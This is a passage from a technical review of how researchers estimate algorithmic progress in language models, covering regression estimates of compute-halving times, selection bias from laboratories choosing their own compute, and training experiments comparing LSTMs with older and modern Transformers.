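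Training compute is about $6ND$, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Growth rates are inversely proportional to doubling times, which gives

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}$$

The published coefficients show how this works:

| Input | Scaling exponent | Year coefficient | Growth in efficiency per year | Doubling time |
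|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.068 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 11.8 years |
| Training tokens | 0.040 | 0.036 | 0.90 | 9.2 months |
| Both together | | | 0.96 | 8.7 months |

Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This estimate is the median over resampled datasets. It corresponds to a fall of about 2.7-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold.

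The researchers collected results for about 400 models from some 200 papers and added 25 evaluations of their own. The scores are perplexities on Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2. Other researchers had used these texts for many years, so old and new models had scores on the same tests. Only 231 models had a known perplexity, date, parameter count and dataset size, and a limit of three models per paper removed some of those.

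To choose an equation, the researchers compared about 90 versions by leaving out one model at a time, fitting the equation to the rest and checking how well it predicted the missing one. The preferred version gives each text collection its own $A$ and $B$ but shares the exponents and year coefficients. It omits the irreducible loss $E$, which they could not estimate precisely from the data. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

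Versions in which the scaling exponents change over the years predicted the models left out of the fit almost as well. The data therefore don't show whether new methods multiplied the value of compute by the same factor at every scale or made the scaling curve steeper. The 8.4-month figure is based on the assumption that the factor was the same at every scale.

The split of the gain between parameters and tokens is much less reliable than the total. Neither year coefficient is statistically significant. In the resampled datasets, whenever one was negative the other was positive, so their errors largely cancelled in the combined rate. Ho adds in his 2026 essay for Epoch AI that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gain from tokens to parameters. The apparent dominance of data efficiency is consistent with the result for image classifiers, because Erdil and Besiroglu's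 equation has compute itself as an input, whereas in the language equation parameters and tokens together make up compute, so a gain in either saves compute.

The combined rate also depends on how the data are counted. Ho and colleagues took $D$ to be the size of the training set. Counting repeated passes through the same text as well gives medians between 3.5 and 9.2 months, depending on how much weight a repeated pass gets and what is assumed about models whose number of passes is unknown.

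Perplexities from older and newer models are also not perfectly comparable. In this study, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by about 10%, and changes in text preparation could have effects of the same size. Undoing some formatting quirks in WikiText-103 lowered perplexity by about 10%, and splitting rare words into pieces lowered it by about 30% in one LSTM. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a fixed-size training set cut a 1.3-billion-parameter model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, equivalent to nearly four years of measured progress. Ho and colleagues expect most of these differences to act as noise or to affect few models, but acknowledge that the switch to word pieces may exaggerate progress around the time of the first GPT models.

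Longer context also contributes, because models that can use more of the preceding text predict the next token better. The researchers roughly estimate that the yearly benefit is 10% to 60% of the measured algorithmic gain. This benefit can be treated as a distortion or as real progress, depending on the purpose of the measurement, since several algorithmic advances were meant to make longer contexts practical.

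### The 22,000-fold total and the Transformer

Ho and colleagues extrapolate from their rate to estimate that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period. The AI systems in their data date from 2012 to 2023, but they start the calculation in 2014, the year of the earliest system with known training compute.

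Compounding makes the total gain far less certain than the rate. A halving time of 8.4 months implies a gain of about 20,000-fold over ten years but only 7,400-fold over nine. Over ten years, the ends of the 95% interval imply gains of about 340-fold and 100 million-fold. No pair of models in the dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold, but the researchers would not expect one, because nobody trained the early designs with enormous amounts of compute. They call the extrapolation naive and warn that some methods help only at large scale, while others stop helping at that scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tries to explain the 22,000-fold figure through experiments on individual innovations.

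Ho and colleagues estimated the Transformer's share of the total by adding a coefficient that multiplies the loss of every Transformer by the same factor. The dataset has 103 Transformers and 127 other models, mostly LSTMs and similar networks. The Transformer lowers reducible loss by 4.6%, with an interval of 3% to 7%. Because the fitted exponents are small, an older design would need 7.2 times as much compute to get the same improvement, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. On a logarithmic scale, that is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold total, or nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

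These figures assume a compute budget of $10^{25}$ FLOP, but the estimate at $10^{22}$ is almost the same, at 6.6. The equation lowers every Transformer's loss by the same percentage, so the estimated gain can hardly grow with scale. The researchers also did not adjust for context length, and Transformers benefit more than LSTMs from long passages. When they excluded Transformers, the central estimate of the doubling time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, too wide to tell whether the older designs were improving.

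The uncertainty in the main estimate has since grown. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues still estimate that compute requirements halved about every eight months, but their 90% interval runs from around 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly reduction of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold. In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives the same yearly range but labels it a 95% interval, and attributes it to updated data. Ho also reports that Parker Whitfill, an economist, found an error in the study's code, but says it did not change the numbers very much.

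### Capability scores and training compute

Perplexity on old text collections is a poor measure of the abilities people use recent models for, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues, combines 38 benchmarks to get a longer record. It gives each model one capability score and each benchmark one difficulty score. The predicted result depends on the difference between the two scores and is 50% when they are equal. Because many models were tested on several benchmarks, the fit puts all 179 models on a common scale even though no two benchmarks cover the same set of models. On this scale GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

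To find the rate of algorithmic progress, the researchers relate capability to training compute $F$ by a straight line on a logarithmic axis:

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

The slope $k$ measures how much extra compute raises capability, and $b$ measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of $e^{\Delta b/k}$.

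The earlier regressions estimated the effects of compute and time together. Here the researchers first estimated $k$ from families of models that one developer had trained at different sizes with the same methods and data, so that differences in algorithms could not distort it. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each. The average $k$ was 0.168. With that slope they worked out $b$ for the other models, and among those at the frontier of capability it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly reduction in compute is therefore

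$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate excludes distilled models because their compute figures omit the larger model that helped train them. Including them, along with a family of Alibaba's Qwen models, lowers the rate slightly, to 5-fold.

The estimated effect of compute differs across the three model families. The slopes are 0.18 for LLaMA, 0.20 for LLaMA 2 and 0.12 for LLaMA 3.1, which give yearly reductions of about 5-fold, 4-fold and 20-fold. The researchers could not explain why the third slope is so low. They distrusted it but had no strong reason to drop it. Its inclusion is a large part of why their overall estimate ranges from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

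They also tried several other calculations on the same data:

| How the researchers estimated the rate | Yearly reduction in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Slope from model families, frontier of capability | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Slope from model families, frontier of algorithmic quality | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| Slope from all models together, ignoring date | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| Least squares with compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
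| Direct observation of models with similar capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The two frontiers consist of different models. The capability frontier contains the models that scored highest when they came out, and the algorithmic-quality frontier contains those with the highest $b$, regardless of size.

The gap between 2.7-fold and 20-fold shows how much the estimate depends on $k$. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the slope of a single line fitted through all the models, ignoring their dates, also includes the benefit of better algorithms. That slope is 0.22, which makes algorithmic progress look slow. In a standard least-squares regression with date as a second input, capability rises by 0.37 a year at fixed compute, and a 20-fold reduction then implies a slope of only about 0.12. The paper warns that this method has trouble separating the effects of compute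 and date because the two are so closely correlated. Direct observation doesn't need a slope, but it relies on short lines and few models.

All the versions that use $k$ assume it stays the same as algorithms improve. The paper warns that an innovation could raise $k$ itself, in which case the saving would depend on scale. The researchers did not have enough frontier models with very different compute budgets to test this.

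### Laboratories that choose their own compute

Regressions on calendar time treat all developers in a given year as equally good at using compute. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this assumption could seriously distort the results. Laboratories differ in the quality of their methods, and outsiders cannot see most of the difference. If a laboratory tests its methods in small experiments and uses the results to decide how much compute to spend on the full model, the regression mixes the effect of compute with the effect of the hidden methods, a problem known as omitted-variable bias.

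The bias is easiest to derive when data is the only input. Suppose that a model has as many parameters as it can use and that the irreducible loss is zero. The true relation is then

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the hidden quality of one laboratory's methods compared with the trend for its time. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.7 is worth about as much as doubling the dataset. Its average is zero and it has no correlation with the date, because the year coefficient already covers the trend. The researcher cannot observe $\varepsilon$, so the fitted equation leaves it out.

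Let $g$ be the yearly growth in $\ln D$, and let $x$ be the part of $\ln D$ that the calendar does not explain. A model with more data than is usual for its date has a positive $x$. The regression estimates the value of data by comparing $x$ with the loss. When $x$ rises by 1, $\ln L$ falls by $\beta$ because of the extra data. It falls by a further $\beta s$ if hidden quality tends to rise by $s$ at the same time, where

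$$s = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, \varepsilon)}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

In a large sample the estimated exponent is therefore

$$\hat\beta = \beta(1+s)$$

The fit must still reproduce the average yearly fall in $\ln L$. Hidden quality has no trend, so it does not affect that total, and

$$\hat\beta g + \hat\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta g + \beta_{\text{year}}$$

Any excess credit to data comes out of the credit to time. Let $r = \beta_{\text{year}}/\beta$ be the true rate of algorithmic progress. Combining the two equations gives the estimated rate:

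$$\hat r = \frac{\hat\beta_{\text{year}}}{\hat\beta} = \frac{r - sg}{1+s}$$

If laboratories with better methods also use more data, $s$ is positive and the estimate is too low. If they use less data, $s$ is negative and the estimate is too high, provided that $s$ stays above −1. For example, if the true rate is 0.45 and $g$ is 1, meaning that datasets grow 2.7-fold a year, an $s$ of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.21 and an $s$ of −0.2 gives 0.81.

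Either sign is plausible. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make $s$ positive. But a company with better methods may need less data to win, which would make $s$ negative. Whitfill imagines Anthropic and xAI competing to release the best model. If Anthropic's algorithms were good enough to win with a modest amount of data, and it cared only about being ahead, it would have no reason to use more.

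To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated losses for the actual dates and dataset sizes in Ho and colleagues' data. He set true progress at 45% a year, about half of what they had found for data efficiency, and ran 1,000 simulations at each level of correlation between dataset size and hidden quality. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and at 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill cautions that the exact figures depend on how much hidden quality varies between laboratories. He assumed that its standard deviation was half the average progress since the starting date.

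*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relaxes the assumption that all laboratories are equal by giving each developer its own coefficient. In one version of its estimates, shared algorithmic progress is equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute, while the efficiency factors of individual models differ 186-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Variation that large could cause substantial bias of the kind Whitfill describes. The developer coefficients remove only differences that persist across a company's models, so some of the bias remains if a company changes its compute budget in response to how good a particular method is.

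### Fitted exponents and experimental exponents

Whitfill also points to evidence that the correlation may be negative. Ho and colleagues estimate an exponent for data of 0.04, while experiments that train models of different sizes with the same method give about 0.37. These experiments cannot have this selection bias, because the researcher holds the algorithm fixed. If selection explains the difference, $s$ is strongly negative and the published rate is too high. Replacing 0.04 with 0.37 in the denominator would lower the estimated gain in data efficiency from roughly 2.5-fold a year to 1.1-fold, which is about nine times slower on a logarithmic scale. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and notes that the exponents could differ for many other reasons.

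His own equations suggest that selection is not the only cause of the gap. A higher exponent for data attributes more of the yearly fall in loss to data and less to algorithms. If the true exponent is 0.37, the year coefficient has to drop from 0.036 to $0.036 - 0.33g$, which is negative unless datasets grew by less than about 12% a year. Training sets have grown much faster, about 50-fold in less than five years from GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V3. In the one-input case, then, selection could explain the whole gap only if algorithms had been getting worse. Selection may well account for part of the gap, but the factor of nine is not a reliable correction.

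Ho and colleagues had already noticed the low exponents and offered a different explanation. Two well-known scaling laws, one with a small exponent for compute and one with larger exponents for parameters and data, predict very different losses below about $10^{18}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP and above $10^{22}$. Between those limits, their slopes are similar. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between $4 \times 10^{17}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, so the two laws are hard to tell apart with this data. This reasonably explains why the fitted exponents need not match the experimental ones. It doesn't make the estimated rate of progress more reliable, however, because that rate is a ratio with the same exponents in the denominator.

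The missing irreducible loss could also explain the small exponents. Loss flattens out as it approaches a floor, so an equation without a floor needs a smaller exponent to follow the same curve. Ho and colleagues gave this explanation little weight because adding a floor hardly changed the exponents and moved the doubling time only to 8.8 months. But that fit put the floor at or close to zero, so it does not show what the exponents would be with a realistic floor.

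In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts the central criticism, calling the assumption that all laboratories are equally good at any one time "clearly false". He says that growth rates might be as much as nine times lower than his paper's estimate, which he describes as "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold a year, partly because different approaches all indicate rapid progress. That agreement is weaker support than it seems because, as Whitfill argues, the same problem affects nearly every attempt to infer algorithmic progress from published systems. The developers of those systems chose their own compute.

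The 6-fold estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is less vulnerable to this problem than the other estimates, because its slope comes from models that share a training recipe. But those twelve models all come from one company, and their slope varies enough that the estimate can range from 4-fold to 20-fold.

Whitfill suggests two remedies. One is to find something that changed how much compute laboratories used without affecting the quality of their algorithms, as a delayed chip shipment might, and to estimate the value of compute from those changes alone. The other is to run experiments in which the researcher, rather than the developer, decides how much compute each algorithm gets.

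## Training experiments that compare old and new language-model designs

When researchers train old and new designs themselves, they decide how much compute each design gets, which removes the selection bias that Whitfill describes. They can also train every model on the same text and give every model the same test. These experiments are expensive, which limits them to very small models.

Hans Gundlach and six co-authors ran the most detailed experiments of this kind for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to know which innovations could explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to better algorithms. The current version accounts for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023, most of it from two changes whose benefit grows with compute. Earlier versions put the gain at 6,930-fold.

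### Reverting one component at a time

An ablation experiment removes one component of a model, or replaces it with an older version, to see how much it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and trained it on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP. They swapped in older components one at a time and tried at least three learning rates for each variant. To compare the variants, they measured how much compute each one needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest level that all of them reached. That is a weak standard, equivalent to picking at random among about 200 equally likely tokens.

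The activation function is the non-linear step inside each feed-forward layer. Position encoding gives the model the order of the tokens, which attention alone does not account for. Normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers to keep them in a stable range. The optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of text, and the schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training.

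| Component | Older choice | Newer choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of normalization | After each layer's main operation | Before it | 1.87× |
| Optimizer | SGD | AdamW | 1.67× |
| Position encoding | Sinusoidal | Rotary | 1.44× |
| Activation function | GeLU | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Type of normalization | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| Learning-rate schedule | Inverse square root or linear | Cosine | Under 1.05× |
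| Optimizer | Adam | AdamW | About 1× |

None of these changes doubles efficiency, though some have benefits that a FLOP count doesn't include. RMSNorm and newer learning-rate schedules make training more stable. FlashAttention computes attention while moving less data in and out of the chip's slower memory, which saves time without reducing the number of operations.

Multiplying the gains from separate changes overstates their combined effect. The researchers also trained a "Retro Transformer", which approximates the 2017 recipe by reverting the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule together. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern Transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but the measured advantage is only 1.33-fold. The modern Transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM is 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold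 advantage expected from multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a design depend on one another. An old component may perform worse inside a modern Transformer than it did in its original design, so reverting only that component would make its replacement look more valuable than it was. Optimizers show a similar dependence. Adam makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

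The size of the shortfall depends on how the researchers compare the models. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from lines fitted to models of many sizes. When the researchers instead compare the training curves of individual models, the modern Transformer's advantage is 2.7-fold over the Retro Transformer, much closer to the predicted 3.55, and 5.9-fold over the LSTM.

Either way, the gains at this scale are far too small to explain a factor of 22,000. For improvements they did not test, the researchers multiplied 7.9 by rough estimates from other studies: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better training data and 1.6 for better tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. The product is about 76, which leaves a 290-fold gap. They therefore tested whether some of the gains grow with compute.

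### Training each design at many sizes

The researchers trained the modern and Retro Transformers at 12 sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the LSTM at 16 sizes, from about 1.6 million to 20.5 million. All the models used the same tokenizer and trained on C4, a large collection of web text. Each model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, twice as many as in the ablations, so that training would not stop before the most efficient point. By the $6ND$ formula, training took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP for the largest Transformer and about $10^{17}$ for the largest LSTM. Training GPT-3 took more than a million times as much compute as either. The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

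A badly tuned LSTM would make the Transformer look better than it is, so the researchers put equal effort into tuning each design. At each of 11 sizes, they tested eight learning rates on 5% of the usual training text and fitted a parabola to the results to estimate the best rate. They then fitted a formula for how the best rate changes with model size. The LSTM followed a strong recipe from 2017. The main change was leaving out dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, because the best small LSTM did worse with it, reaching a loss of 6.5 instead of 5.9. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the one-layer version at every size.

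For each design, the researchers took the lowest loss achieved at each level of compute, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a scaling law to the rest:

| Design | Coefficient | Scaling exponent | Fall in reducible loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 14% |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 19% |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 19% |

The LSTM's line is less steep, so the LSTM falls further behind as compute grows. It needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The 29-fold figure seems to rely on extrapolation. The modern Transformer's fitted line reaches 4.4 at about $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, so an LSTM would need about $10^{18}$ FLOP, roughly ten times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments.

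Most of the change in slope came with the switch from the LSTM to the 2017-style Transformer. The later improvements made the line only slightly steeper.

### The formula for a growing gain

Suppose that reducible loss is $aC^{-\alpha}$ for the old design and $bC^{-\beta}$ for the new one. When the new design uses compute $C$, the old design matches it with compute $C_{\text{old}}$ if

$$a\,C_{\text{old}}^{-\alpha} = b\,C^{-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad C_{\text{old}} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\beta/\alpha}$$

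Dividing by $C$ gives the compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C} = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

If the two exponents are equal, the power of $C$ is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design has the larger exponent, the gain grows with compute. With $\beta/\alpha - 1 = 0.4$, for example, ten million times more compute multiplies the gain by $(10^7)^{0.4}$, or about 630. A design that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 8 in a small experiment would then cut it by a factor of about 5,000 at the larger scale.

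The fitted exponents are close to this example. The exponent of $C$ is 0.39 for the modern Transformer compared with the LSTM, and 0.33 for the Retro Transformer compared with the LSTM. It is only about 0.04 for the modern Transformer compared with the Retro Transformer, so ten million times more compute would roughly double the modern Transformer's gain over the Retro one.

With the same formula's fitted coefficients, the LSTM and Retro Transformer lines cross at a few trillion FLOP. Below that, the older LSTM design would be more efficient.

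### Splitting compute between parameters and data

The other change whose benefit varies with scale is how developers divide compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law and used it to recommend spending most additional compute on enlarging the model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind used their own scaling law to recommend increasing parameters and tokens at similar rates, and they demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla.

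Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of the change instead of measuring it. They took the 2022 law as correct and used it to predict the loss of a model that follows the 2020 recommendation. Under the older rule, in their reconstruction,

$$N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6}\,C^{0.73}, \qquad D = 4.6 \times 10^{4}\,C^{0.27}$$

Under the newer rule, $N$ grows as $C^{0.45}$ and $D$ as $C^{0.55}$. At $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, their estimate of a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the two rules give very different models:

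| Rule | Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan (2020) | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.43 |

More than four-fifths of the Kaplan model's reducible loss comes from training on too little text. A model with the Chinchilla split could reach the same reducible loss of 0.53 with about $3.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, 3.7 times less compute than the Kaplan model uses.

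The saving changes with scale because the two rules recommend almost the same split at one level of compute and diverge on both sides of it. At $10^{19}$ FLOP the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 270 million parameters and the Chinchilla rule one of about 230 million, so switching saves almost nothing. With less compute than that, the Kaplan rule makes the model too small. With more, it makes the model too large and trains it on too little text. The paper's formula gives these savings:

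| Compute under the Kaplan rule (FLOP) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| $10^{16}$ | 2.6× |
| $10^{19}$ | 1.0× |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.8× |
| $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ | 3.7× |
| $10^{23}$ | 7.3× |
| $10^{24}$ | 18× |

The two rules differed least within the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, so experiments there would have shown little sign that their rule would go wrong for larger models.

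These savings assume that developers followed the 2020 rule, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models it is unclear what split the developers were aiming for. GPT-3 did not follow the rule exactly. At GPT-3's budget, the rule would have called for about 510 billion parameters, and correcting that split would have given a gain of about 11-fold. OpenAI chose a much smaller model and more text, and the same loss formula gives a gain of only about threefold for correcting that choice. This agrees with Ho and colleagues' estimate of two- to fourfold for the largest models of the time.

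### Rebuilding the total for 2023

To estimate how much algorithms had improved by 2023, the researchers extended their fitted lines to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and combined the gains at that level:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to 2017-style Transformer with the Kaplan split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan split to Chinchilla split | 3.7× | 16% |
| Innovations with the same gain at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
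| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The 352 and the 3.7 come from a single larger number. The Retro Transformers in the experiments already had plenty of text for their size, so their advantage over the LSTM includes the benefit of the Chinchilla split. That advantage is 1,309-fold at the 2023 budget. The rounded coefficients give nearly the same result in the formula for a growing gain:

$$\left(\frac{39.7}{74.9}\right)^{1/0.067} \times \left(1.3 \times 10^{22}\right)^{0.089/0.067 - 1} \approx 1{,}400$$

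The researchers divided 1,309 by 3.7 to estimate what the Transformer would have gained under the older rule. On a logarithmic scale, the 1,309-fold gain makes up 88% of the total.

The factor of 2.6 is roughly the 1.33-fold advantage of the modern Transformer over the Retro one multiplied by the 2-fold gain estimated for mixture-of-experts models. The researchers took the 2-fold estimate from other studies because mixture-of-experts models are hard to train well at small sizes, and they assumed the gain was the same at every scale. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, cites later estimates that are larger and grow with compute.

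A 3,360-fold gain is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain from Ho and colleagues. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the difference could come from better data, better tokenizers, errors in their exponents or many small innovations they did not test. Multiplying by their rough factors for data (3) and tokenizers (1.6) would raise the total to about 16,000 and nearly close the gap. But this calculation assumes that the factors multiply fully and are the same at every scale, and the ablations give reason to doubt the first assumption.

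The 22,000-fold figure is so uncertain that it is compatible with both 3,360-fold and 16,000-fold. The experiments show that a few changes could produce a gain of roughly this size, but a close match would not confirm either estimate.

The two estimates are closer as annual rates than they first appear. The paper compares its own rate of about 2.1-fold a year, or 3,360-fold over 11 years, with Ho and colleagues' 2.83-fold a year. But at 2.83-fold a year, a 22,000-fold gain takes less than ten years. Spread over the same 11 years, that gain is about 2.5-fold a year.

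The total also depends on the compute budget, which the researchers chose from the growth trend for notable models. GPT-4, released in 2023, used about 1,500 times as much compute as that budget. At GPT-4's budget, the formula makes the Transformer's gain over the LSTM about 11 times larger, although the algorithms are the same. The total would also change if another reference algorithm replaced the LSTM.

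### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 2023 figure depends on extending both lines far beyond the experiments. The largest Transformer used about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, so its line must extend nearly five more powers of ten. The LSTM's line must extend further, because a 1,309-fold gain means an LSTM would need about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match the Transformer, about 170 million times the compute of the largest LSTM in the experiments.

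In an essay for Epoch AI that discusses the first version of the paper, Anson Ho calls the method "heroically extrapolating". He points out that the difference in slope could depend on scale. The lines might continue to diverge, or the gap might stop growing at a level of compute the experiments did not reach. Ho got the impression from talking to Gundlach that the experiments were so small because of a shortage of compute.

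Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the LSTM's and the modern Transformer's exponents, which is 0.026. Changing it by 25% means changing an exponent by only about 0.006:

| How they changed the LSTM's line | Total with a 25% smaller difference | Total with a 25% larger difference |
|---|---|---|
| Keep its measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP | 485× | 35,860× |
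| Keep its coefficient | 17× | 2.16 million× |

Keeping the measured loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP is the more reasonable test, since changing the exponent alone also moves the line away from the losses the researchers observed. The total still varies by a factor of more than 70, but the share from scale-dependent changes is more stable and stays above half in all these cases. Changing the assumed irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 affects the total much less.

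This sensitivity probably explains why the total has changed between versions. The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the ICML 2026 conference still gives 6,930-fold. In the paper's first version, the researchers used batches half the size and looked for the best learning rate at as few as four model sizes, compared with 11 in the current version. With the new training runs, the measured gain at a loss of 5.3 rose from 6.3-fold to 7.9-fold while the extrapolated total fell by half, which suggests that the lines now diverge more slowly. If the LSTM's exponent were 0.065 instead of 0.067, the current total would roughly double. The stated 95% interval for that exponent, 0.066 to 0.068, covers only the scatter around the fitted line and not the effect of training the models differently.

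The choice of settings is a greater concern for the LSTM than for the Transformer. Other researchers using the same tokenizer and similar data had found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106 for Transformers, close to the 0.093 in these experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how LSTMs scale, so they could not check the LSTM's exponent in the same way. They acknowledge that a more thorough search for settings at every model size might improve it, and note that researchers took years to learn how to scale Transformers well. Similarly, researchers long considered the optimizer SGD much worse than Adam for training Transformers, until a later study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

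The best design for a very large LSTM is also unclear. One layer worked best in these experiments, but that may not hold at $10^{25}$ FLOP. The models processed passages of only 128 tokens, which may hide some of the Transformer's advantage on longer text. The estimates could therefore be too high or too low.

The division of the gain between the Transformer (352-fold) and the Chinchilla change (3.7-fold) is even less certain than their product. The factor of 3.7 comes from the 2022 scaling law, whose compute exponent is about 0.154, but the researchers divide it out of a gain based on their own, smaller exponents. Under the 2022 law, the Kaplan split raises reducible loss by about 22% at the 2023 budget. With the Retro Transformer's exponent of 0.089, making up for that increase would take about nine times as much compute, not 3.7 times. Using nine would shift some of the gain from the Transformer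 to the Chinchilla change and leave the 3,360-fold total unchanged.

All the models learned from the same data, so the experiments cannot show whether better text would shift the lines or make them steeper. The researchers also did not measure each modern component's effect on the slope separately. They inferred that each has little effect because changing four of them together had little effect. That could be wrong if one component made the line steeper and another made it flatter.

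The evidence that the gain grows with scale is much stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023. Within the tested range, the two Transformers have almost the same slope, and the LSTM has a clearly lower one. A gain of hundreds or thousands of times at the scale of commercial models requires that difference in slope to persist at scales where nobody has trained an LSTM.

### Sorting innovations by their need for compute

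Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tried to sort a wider range of innovations by whether they need a lot of compute. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute. A compute-dependent advance helps little or even hurts performance at low compute, but helps much more at high compute. They see the difference as a matter of degree, with no single threshold between low and high compute.

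The researchers first estimated gains from published results. They then trained versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. Each run lasted 50,000 training steps, although fully training the standard version of the larger model takes about 600,000. They calculated the gain by dividing the number of steps the baseline took to reach a given loss by the number the modified model took.

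Two of the innovations change how attention works. Sparse attention compares each token with only some of the earlier ones. In multi-query attention, the parallel attention operations in a layer share one set of keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text.

| Innovation | Classification | Estimate from published results | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
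| Transformer | Dependent | 20–50× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixture of experts | Dependent | 7–11× | Not tested | Not tested |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8–7× | 0.52× | 0.96× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 1× | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Layer normalization | Independent | 1.67× | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | Independent | 1.7× | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1× | 1.06× | 1.00× |
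| The last three together | Independent | Not estimated | 3.48× | 1.80× |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that the experiments support their classification. Layer normalization and rotary encoding helped at both model sizes, while sparse and multi-query attention made the smaller model less efficient and had little effect on the larger one. They also conclude that hardware limits would slow progress but not stop it, because some innovations work even with little compute.

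The experiments are weaker evidence for the classification than this suggests. The combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent changes fell from 3.48-fold to 1.80-fold when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, these changes would also depend on scale, because their benefit would shrink as models grow. The supposedly compute-dependent changes never did better than the baseline by the paper's own measure, so the experiments do not show that they help at larger scales. Two model sizes so close together, both trained for a fraction of the usual time, are not enough to establish a trend in either group.

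Some of the published figures also conflict. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, both lower than the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, a method that reaches the baseline's loss within the 50,000 steps has a gain of at least 1, but the listed gains for these two methods are 0.96 and 0.93.

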